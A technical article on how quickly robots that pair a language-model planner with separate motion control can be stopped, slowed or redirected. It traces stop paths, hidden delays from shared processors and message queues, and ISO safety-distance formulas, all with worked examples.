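# Override latency in robots that separate language-model planning from motion control

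## How these robots are built and what an override is

Override latency is the time from an event that calls for intervention in a robot's motion until the robot reaches the required state, usually standstill. Many robots now take instructions in ordinary language through a large language model, which takes from a tenth of a second to several seconds to respond. The motors need new commands hundreds of times a second, so designers run the language model and the motion software as separate processes at different rates. A stop signal can enter this split architecture at several points, each with its own delay.

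### From an instruction to the joints

The *planner* is a language model, usually one that also takes camera images (a vision-language model). If someone tells the robot to put the cup on the shelf, the planner uses that sentence and a picture of the room to produce the next step, which is first to pick up the cup and later to carry it to the shelf. Each step can be a short phrase, a call to a ready-made function, or a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the goal.

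The *policy*, a second and usually much smaller learned model, combines that step with current camera images and joint positions. It outputs motion commands, such as a new position for the wrist or a new opening for the fingers, often in short batches called action chunks. The *controller* runs below the policy. Hundreds of times a second or more, it compares each joint's position with the commanded position and drives the motor to reduce the difference.

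Each layer corrects a different kind of error. If someone nudges the arm, the controller brings it back on course within milliseconds. If someone slides the cup ten centimetres to the left, the policy has to change the reach. If the robot is reaching for the wrong cup, the planner has to correct it.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family, released in July 2026, splits planning and motor control between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that is told to put a watering can in a bin on a bottom shelf, walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it over. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), works out the steps and tracks progress until the task is done. A separate vision-language-action model, or VLA, serves as the policy, converting images and language into motor commands. Developers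 can replace this VLA with other software. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), ER 2 passes motor execution to whichever VLA or navigation function the developer has declared as a tool, and keeps computing the next step while the robot moves.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, uses three layers in its Helix 02 system of January 2026. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a planner, System 2, that passes a goal vector to System 1, a policy that turns camera, touch and joint data into position targets for the whole body. System 0 then tracks those targets and keeps the robot upright. System 0 does the controller's job, but it is a neural network with 10 million parameters, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A controller is therefore not necessarily conventional software that an engineer can read line by line.

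A split architecture can also work without a learned policy. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025) built theirs from existing parts around a UR3e, a Universal Robots arm. One language-model agent plans, a second turns the plan into calls to fixed functions, and MoveIt2, a standard motion-planning package, computes the path.

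### Why designers split the work

The planner is slower than the motion policy mostly because it is larger. In the first Helix, which Figure introduced in 2025, the planner had 7 billion parameters and the policy 80 million. Figure's *Helix* describes vision-language models as "general, but not fast" and motion policies as "fast but not general". A robot that ran the large model before every movement could move only as fast as that model ran. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) says feedback would then arrive late, and the robot would behave unstably whenever the scene changed.

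Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation*, tested a slow model with and without a fast policy on a two-armed robot at a popcorn stand. The robot had to pick up a paper cup, take the scoop, fill the cup and put it back on the table. With the slow model alone, the system produced actions 3.27 times a second and completed 11 of 20 trials. With the fast policy running alongside it, the system produced actions 32.3 times a second and completed 18 of 20. The slow model's coarse action codes also made it poor at fine alignment with the scoop handle, so speed alone does not explain the gain in success. A rival model that ran everything at one rate produced actions 12.5 times a second and completed 17 trials, so the split system was faster but showed no clear advantage in completing the task over twenty trials.

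Because of the split, the policy works from an old goal. In the first Helix, the planner writes its latest goal vector to shared memory, and the policy reads it from there. Figure trains the two models with a time offset between their inputs, set to match the delay on the real robot. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) describes the result as stale guidance and proposes passing down the slow model's output in pieces before the whole answer is ready. Changing the models' rates alone does not remove the problem. A large gap between the rates leaves the policy with outdated context, as *UniFS* (2026) explains, and a small gap gives up the speed that justified the split.

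The arm keeps moving smoothly while the planner is busy because the policy reuses the last goal it received. This helps in ordinary work but is awkward when somebody wants the robot to do something else, because the arm keeps moving toward the old goal until a new signal reaches a layer that can change its motion.

### Rates, cycle times and reaction times

Manufacturers and researchers usually describe these layers by their rate in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). The cycle time is one second divided by the rate.

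| System | Layer | Rate | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix (2025) | Planner | 7–9 Hz | 111–143 ms |
| Helix (2025) | Policy | 200 Hz | 5 ms |
| Helix 02 (2026) | Policy | 200 Hz | 5 ms |
| Helix 02 (2026) | Controller | 1,000 Hz | 1 ms |
| Zou and colleagues (2025) | Planner | 1–3 Hz | 333–1,000 ms |
| Zou and colleagues (2025) | Policy | 25–30 Hz | 33–40 ms |

Figure calls the Helix 02 planner slow but gives no rate for it. Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, appeared in autumn 2026. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Helix 2.5 completed 56% of tasks in unfamiliar homes but gives no control rates. The two Google announcements also give no control rates for ER 2 or the VLA.

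A cycle time is only a lower bound on reaction time. Take a planner that runs at 7 Hz and starts each calculation as soon as the last one ends. If the cup falls over just before the planner takes in a camera image, the first output that reflects the fall comes 143 milliseconds later. If the cup falls just after, the calculation already under way uses the old picture, and the planner has to finish it and complete another. The delay is then close to 286 milliseconds. Zou and colleagues reach much the same result when they estimate the greatest lag between the observation behind the planner's goal and the observation in front of the policy:

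maximum lag ≈ T_slow + ⌊T_slow / T_fast⌋ × T_fast

T_slow and T_fast are the two cycle times, and the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The sum is about two planner cycles, or 2 seconds at 1 Hz and two-thirds of a second at 3 Hz.

Cameras add further delay because they need time to expose and transmit each image. If a camera delivers 30 images a second to a policy running at 200 Hz, six or seven consecutive commands use the same image, so the robot may take longer than 5 milliseconds to respond to a new obstacle even though it receives a command every 5 milliseconds. The first Helix ran entirely on processors inside the robot, while developers reach ER 2 through an online service, which adds network delay. After a new command arrives, the arm still needs time to slow down.

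### Stopping, slowing, redirecting, taking over

An override is any intervention that makes the robot depart from its current plan. The most familiar override is a stop, but a robot moving too fast near a person may only need to slow down. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* describes a "reduced mode" for this, in which a signal on a safety input switches the arm to a second set of limits on speed, force and other quantities. With a suitable scanner, the arm can also adjust its speed according to how far away a person is.

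To *redirect* a robot means to give it a different goal while it is operating. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises redirection through everyday speech, without technical commands. Sangchai and colleagues demonstrated a mild form, in which a user told their system to swap the order of two actions and the planner produced a new sequence before the arm started. Delay matters little at that point, but if the same correction came during a movement, the arm would keep moving toward the wrong place while the planner worked.

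To *take over* is to replace the robot's commands with a person's own. The person may push the arm by hand or drive it from a teach pendant, the hand-held panel that comes with an industrial robot. The danger is that the person and the planner's software may command the arm at the same time. ISO 10218-1:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, requires that only one source can command motion at a time. In Universal Robots' implementation of this rule, the holder of the pendant can always reclaim control from outside software. The company aims to have its products certified to the standard by January 2027.

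The end point for measuring latency depends on the kind of override. A stop is complete when the robot is at a standstill, a slowdown when its speed falls below the new limit, and a takeover when only the person's commands reach the joints. A redirection is complete when the arm is moving toward the new goal, which can be well after the planner has replied "okay".

### Stop categories

Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power to the motors. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

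A *category 0* stop cuts the power immediately. Each joint then brakes as hard as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The company's arms use this stop when, for example, the safety system detects a fault in itself. In a *category 1* stop, the arm brakes under control, stays on its path, and loses power only once it has stopped. The red emergency button on these arms triggers this stop. A *category 2* stop also brakes the arm under control but leaves the power on so that the arm holds its position. Stepping through a light curtain, a row of beams around the work area, typically triggers one.

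The numbers are not a ranking of stops by urgency or length. Cutting power makes sense when the electronics may be faulty, but a humanoid that depends on its controller for balance, as Helix 02 does, cannot stay balanced without power to its legs.

Stops are also named for who or what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, as a backup to other protection. A protective stop is a safety-rated stop that protects people and is usually triggered by a sensor. Universal Robots mostly calls this a safeguard stop, though its glossary also uses "protective stop" for the category 0 case. Because the names vary, comparing manuals requires checking what triggers each stop and what happens to the power.

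### One stop, several latencies

Every stop follows the same sequence. In the example below, an arm is carrying the cup to the shelf when a colleague leans into its path and an operator presses a button. The times are illustrative.

| Moment | In the example | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard begins | The colleague leans into the arm's path | 0 ms |
| Detection | The operator notices | 400 ms |
| Signal sent | The operator presses the button | 900 ms |
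| Signal received | The robot's stop logic registers the press | 920 ms |
| Braking begins | The joints start to slow | 950 ms |
| Standstill | The arm is at rest | 1,250 ms |

For the same stop on the same robot, a software engineer who times from button press to first braking will report a stop latency of 50 milliseconds, while a safety engineer who times from hazard to standstill will report 1,250 milliseconds. Both measurements are correct, but only the second can be used to judge whether the arm will stop in time.

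Published figures also start and end at different points. Universal Robots lets users limit the arm's stopping time, which the company counts from the start of the stop to standstill, so it excludes the operator's hesitation and everything else that happens before the robot acts on the signal. Some figures in seconds measure error rather than stop latency. Hansen and Xu give 0.96 seconds for ER 2 in a test of "moment-finding", and mention sub-second latency in the same passage. The 0.96 seconds is the average time between the moment the model picks out in a video and the correct one.

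Sangchai and colleagues report an average "stop latency" of 1.41 ± 0.14 seconds for a spoken emergency stop while their arm was moving. They conclude that separating planning from control kept the delay under 1.5 seconds "without compromising hardware safety protocols". They do not say which events started and ended the timing. If timing started when the speech software delivered the word "stop", the operator waited longer than 1.41 seconds, because the software first had to record and transcribe the word. If timing ended when the program issued its stop command, the arm was still moving at that point.

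## Finding which stop paths avoid the language model

Sangchai and colleagues credit their stop time to separating planning from control, but this separation can only speed up a stop whose signal would otherwise have gone through the planner. The first task with any robot is therefore to list every way of interrupting it and trace what each signal passes through. The easiest way to do this is to work backwards from the joints, identifying everything that can change or cut off their commands and then what must be running for a stop signal to reach each of those points.

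### Six ways to interrupt an arm

A *hard-wired emergency button* stops the arm whatever the planning software is doing, because it signals the robot's safety circuit over its own wires. A *protective stop* also bypasses the planning software if its sensor, such as a light curtain, connects directly to the robot's safety inputs. An ordinary camera program that looks for people does not qualify. If it runs on the planner's computer, it fails when that computer crashes.

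The *controller's own limits* can also stop the arm when a joint moves too fast or pushes too hard. Many controllers also act when commands stop arriving. Arms from Franka Robotics need a command every millisecond. If one comes late, the arm extends its previous motion, and after 20 missed commands in a row it stops. Universal Robots arms have a similar timeout in their driver for ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a set of open-source libraries that robot programs use to exchange messages. ROS's *Class ReverseInterface* gives a default of 20 milliseconds and a maximum of 1 second for real-time commands. A programmer who raises the timeout to allow for slow calculations also delays this stop.

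A timeout detects only missing commands, so a policy that sends commands on time but toward the wrong cup never triggers it. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a robot on which a separate thread, a part of a program that runs independently, takes commands from a buffer and sends them at the control rate, so that slow calculations do not interrupt the motion. If the policy on such a robot hung, the thread would keep sending commands, and so keep the timeout from expiring, until the buffer ran out.

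A *software pause* is a message from a program to the controller. On Universal Robots arms, a ROS 2 program can send this message to the dashboard server, a command service on the arm's control computer. ROS's *Dashboard client* gives a default timeout of 20 seconds for unanswered requests. That suits slow jobs such as loading a program, but if a pause request were lost, the arm could keep moving for 20 seconds before the operator saw an error message. A program can also pause the arm by sending its current position as the next target. A smoothing setting, which ROS's *UR Hardware interface parameters* puts at 0.03 to 0.2 seconds, then adds some delay before the arm responds.

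A *spoken keyword* can bypass the planner, as "stop" does in Sangchai and colleagues' system, but it still has to go through speech recognition. A *request to the planner*, such as "leave that cup alone", takes the longest route because it goes through both the planner and the policy. In Sangchai and colleagues' tests, one step took about 7 seconds on average and required two language-model requests.

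The table lists what each stop path needs in a typical installation. An ordinary operating system shares the processor among programs and does not guarantee when any of them will run.

| Stop path | Planner | Policy | Network | Shared computer | Ordinary operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired emergency button | No | No | No | No | No |
| Protective stop from a sensor on the safety inputs | No | No | No | No | No |
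| Controller limits | No | No | No | No | Only for limits that are not safety-rated |
| Software pause | No | No | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Spoken keyword | No | No | Often, for transcription | Usually | Yes |
| Request to the planner | Yes | Yes, if the robot has one | Often | Usually | Yes |

Five of the six paths avoid the language model. The software pause and the spoken keyword can still be slow, because they depend on a computer that may be busy running the model.

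### What the split changes

*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for split and undivided versions of a robot's control system. In the undivided version, every batch of motion commands waited for the planner, a vision-language model, to finish and then for the policy, a smaller network, to produce the motion. In the split version, the planner and policy ran as separate processes, and the policy used the planner's newest available output. The planner took 53 milliseconds with 0.8 billion parameters and 193 milliseconds with 8 billion. Preparing the image and running the policy together took 50 milliseconds at every planner size. As the planner grew, the undivided version slowed from 9.7 to 4.1 updates a second, while the split version stayed at 20.

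Wang and colleagues did not time a stop, but we can estimate from their figures the delay when a "stop" reaches the robot as a new instruction. With the 8-billion-parameter planner, the request affects the undivided robot's commands after 193 + 50 = 243 milliseconds at best. If the request just misses the start of a calculation, it takes two full cycles, or 486 milliseconds.

If the robot is split but the stop request still goes to the planner, the best-case delay is again 243 milliseconds, with 193 for the planner and 50 for the policy. In the worst case, both have just started a cycle on older inputs, and the delay is again 2 × 193 + 2 × 50 = 486 milliseconds. The split therefore doesn't shorten the stop delay, even though the robot now updates its motion almost five times as fast.

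The delay shrinks only when the stop request goes straight to the controller. The message takes about a millisecond to arrive if nothing delays it, and a controller running at 500 Hz reads it within another 2 milliseconds.

| Design | Software stop: request to first affected command | Hard-wired stop: press to standstill |
|---|---|---|
| One end-to-end model | 243–486 ms | 350 ms |
| Split, stop request goes through the planner | 243–486 ms | 350 ms |
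| Split, stop request goes directly to the controller | about 3 ms | 350 ms |

The software figures exclude braking and any motion already queued. The hard-wired figure comes from the earlier illustrative example, and that stop does not involve the planner or the policy. For the same arm, speed and load, the hard-wired stop takes 350 milliseconds whether the designer merges the models, separates them or replaces them with faster ones, so a time measured with the red button is not evidence for or against a split. Sangchai and colleagues report a spoken-stop time only for a split robot, so their result cannot show how much delay the split removed.

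An end-to-end robot can also have a stop path that bypasses the model, because a joint controller normally runs beneath the model and a designer can give it a pause input. Separating planning from motion control makes it easier to stop the robot well, because software that already runs without the planner can bring the arm to a smooth halt and keep it there.

### Separate rates and separate authority

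If a robot's stop requests go through the planner, they have to wait for it, because only the planner can change the goal. This is true even though the planner and the policy run at separate rates. A fast software stop requires another component that is allowed to halt the arm. The controller must also give that component precedence over the policy. Otherwise the policy's next command, perhaps 50 milliseconds later, could set the arm moving again.

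Hard-wired stops on Universal Robots arms override motion commands from outside software. According to ROS's *Startup the driver*, an emergency or protective stop pauses the program through which that software moves the arm, and the commands have no effect until a person or another program resumes the paused program.

*Think Only When Needed* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for a slow component that advises a policy. What matters in its system, TOWN-VLA, is "control rights, not only execution rate". TOWN-VLA searches a small memory of past tasks for one that resembles the current instruction, and a fixed rule checks whether the object and the destination match. If they do, the policy receives a short instruction in a set form, such as "put the black bowl on the plate". If they do not, the policy receives the original instruction with every character unchanged. The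 slow component can therefore run without influencing the arm. In an audit of 900 cases, the policy received the original instruction in 525 and an approved replacement in 375.

The experiments behind this rule show that text can be an unreliable way to control a robot. In simulation, adding raw search results to the instruction cut the policy's success rate from 92.47% to 3.00%. In a separate test on 500 starting positions, the policy failed every time, whether the added text was relevant or meaningless. When Zhou and colleagues kept the instruction's set form but named the wrong object, the policy still scored 497 out of 500, and with the wrong destination it scored 496. Apparently it carried out the task it had learned for that scene, and the object or destination named made little difference. Such a policy might also ignore "stop". The failures after added text are no safer, because a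 robot that fails its task can still be moving.

TOWN-VLA raised the number of successes in 150 trials on a physical arm from 79 to 118. It fixes the instruction before the first movement and does not use the slow component again, so it offers no way to stop an arm in motion. It supports the distinction between rate and authority but provides no evidence about stop latency.

*Critic in the Loop* (Yi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small vision-language model, the critic, separate from the planner, to check camera images while the arm works. If the critic detects an accident, the software discards the queued motion commands before asking the planner for a new step, so only the next movement has to wait for the planner. The critic's signal still depends on ordinary software, so it belongs with the software pause in the table of stop paths.

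### The case for splitting and the case for tighter coupling

One advantage of the split that stop times do not measure is that, in some robots, people can inspect what passes between the planner and the motion controller. A user in Sangchai and colleagues' work did this before swapping two steps of the plan. *Libra-VLA* (2026) objects that systems such as OpenHelix pass vectors that people cannot interpret, and its own planner passes down coarse movement commands instead. However, a readable plan does not protect someone who leans into a moving arm's path.

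The boundary between planner and controller is also a natural place to limit the planner's commands. In *A Biomimetic Dual-Brain Architecture for Robotics* (Liang, 2026), the robot's control software defines the permitted skills, units and ranges, and a safety filter on a small embedded controller checks the resulting motion. Such limits can block a skill that doesn't exist or an absurd speed. They do not make the robot stop faster, and an arm moving at a permitted speed to a permitted shelf can still hit someone on the way.

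For overrides, the best argument for separating planning from motion control is that the controller can hold the arm still while the planner works out the next step. A person can then stop the arm immediately and explain the problem afterwards. But the controller has to receive a hold command, or the policy will keep moving the arm toward the old goal.

Those who prefer tighter coupling cite that old goal as a drawback. In simulated long tasks, *Acting While Understanding* (2026) replaced a model's current interpretation of the scene with an older, stored one, which lowered its success score from 92.0 to 85.2. Training the policy with delayed inputs and giving it a record of its recent actions raised the score to 91.2. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Without such training, their split robot did slightly worse than the undivided one at three planner sizes and equally well at the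 fourth, but with it the split robot beat the undivided one at all four sizes, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points.

Training a policy to finish its task with outdated goals can fix most of the problems those goals cause in ordinary work. It doesn't help with overrides, because it doesn't make a new goal arrive sooner. Stale goals therefore remain a problem for redirection, where the robot has to understand the new request.

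Tighter coupling also means fewer handoffs, each of which can add a wait or lose a message. In the worst case calculated above, waiting for the policy to finish a cycle took 50 of the 486 milliseconds. For a plain stop, however, the direct path skips both models and has fewer handoffs than either design, so whether the robot has such a path matters more for stopping than whether its models are split.

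### Hidden coupling

A diagram can show a direct line from the pause button to the controller even though the software at both ends shares something with the planner, most obviously the processor. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, simulated a chip that ran an 8-billion-parameter language model and a small backup motion controller. The backup controller was meant to keep the arm working while decisions were pending, but it missed 74% of its deadlines because each long calculation for the language model occupied the chip until it finished. Faster memory alone reduced the misses only to 72%. A design that also split the long calculations into slices, and let the controller run between them, eliminated the misses.

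Speeding up the language model therefore helps little if the controller still has to wait for processor time. The same risk can arise on larger hardware, such as the single graphics card that runs both models of a split robot in *When to Ask for Help* (2026). Routine background tasks also compete for processor time. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) mentions logging, networking and temperature management, and warns that decoding laser-scanner data can take processor time away from a safety monitor.

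Programs that appear as separate boxes on a diagram can also share a thread. In ROS 2, an *executor* runs the function, or callback, that handles each incoming message. One thread may run callbacks for several programs, and a less urgent callback can block a more urgent one, according to ROS's *Executors*. Adding threads does not always help, because callbacks in the same "mutually exclusive" group run one at a time however many threads are free, as ROS's *Using Callback Groups* explains. Python programs often also have a global lock that makes threads take turns. According to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026), adding threads for jobs such as camera streaming can then make the timing worse.

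Message queues can delay a pause message or lose it. The newest ROS 2 executor handles events in order of arrival and sets no limit on how many can wait, so on an overloaded computer a pause may wait behind a growing backlog. Wang and colleagues avoid a backlog by having each process discard everything except the newest message. That works well for camera images, but a pause message needs its own channel, because on a shared one the next image could replace it before any program read it.

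A shared power supply is easier to overlook because it does no harm until it fails. If one breaker feeds both the planner's computer and the device that sends the pause, a fault can cut power to both, and the arm then stops only if its controller is set to stop when it loses the signal.

Testers have to press the pause button while the planner is working at full load. Testing with the planner off will miss most of these problems, because the planner then uses no processor time and fills no queue.

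### A pause message stuck behind the planner

Suppose one computer runs three ROS 2 programs on a single thread. The first sends camera images to the planner and waits for its answer, the second prepares images, and the third passes pause messages to the arm. An operator taps "pause" on a tablet. On a diagram of this system, the message goes from the tablet through the third program to the controller, without passing through the planner.

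The pause message reaches the computer 1 millisecond after the tap. The thread entered the planner's callback 40 milliseconds before the message arrived, and that callback lasts 193 milliseconds, the time Wang and colleagues measured for their largest planner. The message therefore waits 153 milliseconds for the callback to end. An image is also waiting, and the executor happens to process it first, which delays the pause callback by another 15 milliseconds.

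| Event | Planner idle | Planner busy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator taps "pause" | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Message reaches the computer | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Pause callback starts | 1 ms | 169 ms |
| Program sends the command to the controller | 2 ms | 170 ms |
| Controller acts on the command | 4 ms | 172 ms |

The times are illustrative, but an engineer should look for the same pattern in a trace, a record of when each event happened. With the planner busy, the pause takes 172 milliseconds instead of 4, and all the extra time falls between the arrival of the message and the start of its callback. An arm moving at one metre a second travels about 17 centimetres in those 172 milliseconds, before it begins to brake. A programmer who logs only the start of the callback and the sending of the command will record 1 millisecond in both cases and conclude that the path is fast.

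The trace also helps identify the shared part. A gap before the callback starts usually means the message was waiting in a queue or for a thread. If the callback starts promptly but takes much longer than usual, it is probably competing for the processor. A delay after the program sends the command suggests that the network or the controller is slow. When the events happen on different machines, the engineer first has to correct for differences between the machines' clocks. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* notes that even the cameras on one robot can differ in timing and need separate calibration.

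In this example, the first repair is to give the pause program its own process and a higher-priority thread. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes experiments in which a program achieved bounded response times by receiving events on one thread and running callbacks on another, with different priorities. This repair removes the wait for the planner's callback, but the pause program still shares a processor, an operating system and a power supply with the planner. Moving it to a small computer with its own power supply removes all three dependencies. The pause is still a software stop, so the robot still needs a hard-wired button in case that software fails.

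## Working out how fast an override must be

In the example where the pause had to wait for the planner, the arm travelled 17 centimetres before it began to brake. That is harmless if the nearest person is two metres away and dangerous if a hand is ten centimetres away. The time available for an override depends on how far the robot is from causing harm and how fast that gap is closing, so no single latency, including 1.5 seconds, is safe for every robot.

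When an arm approaches a stationary object, the time to collision is the distance divided by the speed. If the arm carries the cup at half a metre a second towards a glass vase 40 centimetres ahead, it will hit the vase in 0.8 seconds unless something slows it. Detection, signalling and braking have to fit into roughly that time. People are harder to allow for because they move too. Safety engineers have one standard formula for a safeguard at a fixed distance from a machine and another for a robot that moves in the same space as a person.

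### The formula for fixed safeguards

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), usually known by its number, ISO 13855:2024, covers how far a light curtain, scanner or similar safeguard must be from a hazard. The machine has to stop before the person who triggered the safeguard can reach the danger. Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

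S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the smallest permitted distance, in millimetres, between the hazard and the place where the safeguard detects a person. It can never be less than 100 millimetres.

K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres a second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm. If someone could reach into the hazard, the engineer starts with 2,000. If S comes out above 500 millimetres, the engineer may recalculate with 1,600, but S must then be at least 500. Suppose T is 0.22 seconds and the last two terms add up to 100 millimetres. S is 540 millimetres at the reaching speed and 452 at the walking speed, so the engineer can use the minimum of 500.

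T is the time from when the safeguard senses someone until the danger has ended, usually when the machine has stopped, so it includes braking. An engineer can calculate T by adding the response time of the safety electronics, the stopping time of the machine and a tolerance, or measure it and use the slowest of ten stops.

D_DS is the reaching distance, or how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before triggering it. Z is a supplement for factors such as measurement errors and brake wear.

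The last two terms can matter as much as the delay. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives an example in *3D detection zone* (2026) of a camera or scanner mounted above a robot. The person walks at 1,600 millimetres a second, and the whole stop takes 0.3 seconds. The only variable is the size of the smallest object that the sensor reliably detects.

| Smallest detectable object | K × T | D_DS | Z | S |
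|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,580 mm |

A sensor that resolves 55 millimetres typically detects the upper arm, so only a forearm and hand can get past it. One that resolves 70 millimetres may miss the whole outstretched arm. Changing from the 70-millimetre sensor to the 55-millimetre one saves 477 millimetres, almost exactly as much as making the 0.3-second stop instantaneous.

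Anyone assessing an industrial robot also has to check which edition of ISO 13855 applies. Where a machine has its own standard, that standard takes precedence over the general one. The standard for industrial robot installations, ISO's *Robotics* (2025; ISO 10218-2:2025), refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which has a single allowance, C, in place of D_DS and Z. The K × T term is the same in both editions, so a delay adds the same distance under either.

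### Turning a distance into a time

If the floor plan already fixes the distance, the engineer can solve the formula for the time:

T = (S − D_DS − Z) / K

With DGUV's allowances and 1.5 metres of space, the finest sensor leaves 0.63 seconds for the whole stop and the coarsest leaves 0.25. With one metre, the finest sensor leaves 0.32 seconds, but the allowances for the coarsest exceed the available space, so even an instantaneous stop would be too late.

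The K × T term on its own gives the distance that a person walks before the stop is complete:

| Time from detection to standstill | Distance walked at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.16 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.80 m |
| 1.41 s | 2.26 m |

The 1.41 seconds is the average Sangchai and colleagues reported for a spoken stop. Using it in this formula is only illustrative, because ISO 13855 covers automatic safeguards, which respond to the person's approach itself, while a spoken stop works only if somebody notices the danger and decides to speak. The average also gives too short a distance, because the standard requires the slowest of ten measured stops. If the reported spread of 0.14 seconds is one standard deviation, a stop that much slower than average takes 1.55 seconds, during which a person walks 2.48 metres.

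The robot's physical halt, rather than slow software, can be the main cause of a long response time. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, put a Unitree G1 humanoid behind a light curtain and added up the delays between an interrupted beam and a stable stand. Their worst case is about 1.1 seconds, of which the robot's own halt takes up to one second. A humanoid that brakes too hard can fall over, and one that receives the stop signal in mid-step has to put its foot down first.

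The 1.1-second figure is based on the wireless safety message taking at most 39 milliseconds, but the timeout on that link allows up to 192. With the full timeout, the worst case rises to 1.27 seconds and the walking distance from 1.76 to 2.04 metres. The longer time is safer to design with, because the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to reach a stable stand in twelve trials in which Ding and colleagues cut the communication. Even if sensing and signalling were instantaneous, a person could walk 1.6 metres while the robot came to its slowest halt. The robot may also be walking toward the light curtain, which the basic formula leaves out.

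### When the robot moves too

*Speed and separation monitoring* lets a person and a robot share a space without a barrier by slowing or stopping the robot to keep them apart. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors two fields around the arm. The arm runs at full speed while the outer field is empty, slows in proportion as a person approaches through it, and stops if the person enters the inner field.

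The inner field has to cover the protective separation distance, the shortest distance permitted between the person and any dangerous moving part. The formula for this distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 for collaborative robots. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 revision moved the separation formulas into Annex L of ISO 10218-2 and made them binding. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give the criterion as:

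S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts braking, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a body part that gets past the sensor undetected. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If both speeds and the deceleration are constant, the formula becomes:

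S_p = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + v_r² / (2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, a is the robot's deceleration, T_r is the reaction time from sensing to the start of braking, and T_s is the braking time, v_r / a. Yang and colleagues include a learned model's computation time in T_r, so if a stop command passes through the planner, the planner's delay adds directly to the distance required between the person and the robot.

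In this example, a person walks at 1.6 metres a second toward an arm that approaches at 0.5 metres a second and needs 0.3 seconds to brake. The table compares two reaction times and leaves out C, Z_d and Z_r.

| Distance covered | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 1.41 s |
|---|---|---|
| By the person, during reaction and braking | 0.640 m | 2.736 m |
| By the robot, during reaction | 0.050 m | 0.705 m |
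| By the robot, during braking | 0.075 m | 0.075 m |
| Total | 0.77 m | 3.52 m |

Each tenth of a second of reaction time adds 21 centimetres to the total, because the two approach each other at a combined 2.1 metres a second. The second column assumes that the 1.41 seconds ended when braking began. If it ended at standstill, the reaction time was only 1.11 seconds and the total is 2.89 metres. The total is uncertain by 63 centimetres because the end point is not stated.

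The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has its own formula for moving hazards when the direction of the person's approach is unknown. It adds a term for the machine's movement, which Pilz gives as:

S_M = v_0 × T − (d / 2) × t_m² + (a / 2) × t_SRP/CS²

In this formula, v_0 is the machine's starting speed, d is its deceleration, a is its possible acceleration, t_m is the braking time and t_SRP/CS is the response time of the safety electronics. For the arm above, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and no acceleration, S_M is 0.125 metres, the same as in the two robot rows of the table.

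The acceleration term matters when a learned policy drives the arm, because the policy can speed the arm up while the stop signal is still on its way. An acceleration of one metre per second squared adds 5 millimetres of travel over 0.1 seconds but 99 centimetres over 1.41 seconds. A speed limit that does not depend on the policy caps the extra travel.

### What a slow reaction costs in robot speed

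At many workstations the distance is fixed, so only the robot's speed can be adjusted. Yang and colleagues describe an arm that passes components to workers, with a separation of at most 1.5 metres. They assume a robot speed of 1 metre a second, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and 0.33 metres for the three allowances. The required distance is then 1.9 metres, which is 0.4 metres more than the layout allows.

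The designer can turn the formula round to find the highest speed that does fit. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use the following version, in which d_0 is the current distance and C covers all the allowances:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (d_0 − C)) − a × T_r − v_h

For the 1.5-metre workstation, it gives these limits:

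| Reaction time | Highest permitted robot speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.90 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.72 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.27 m/s |
| 0.73 s or more | none |

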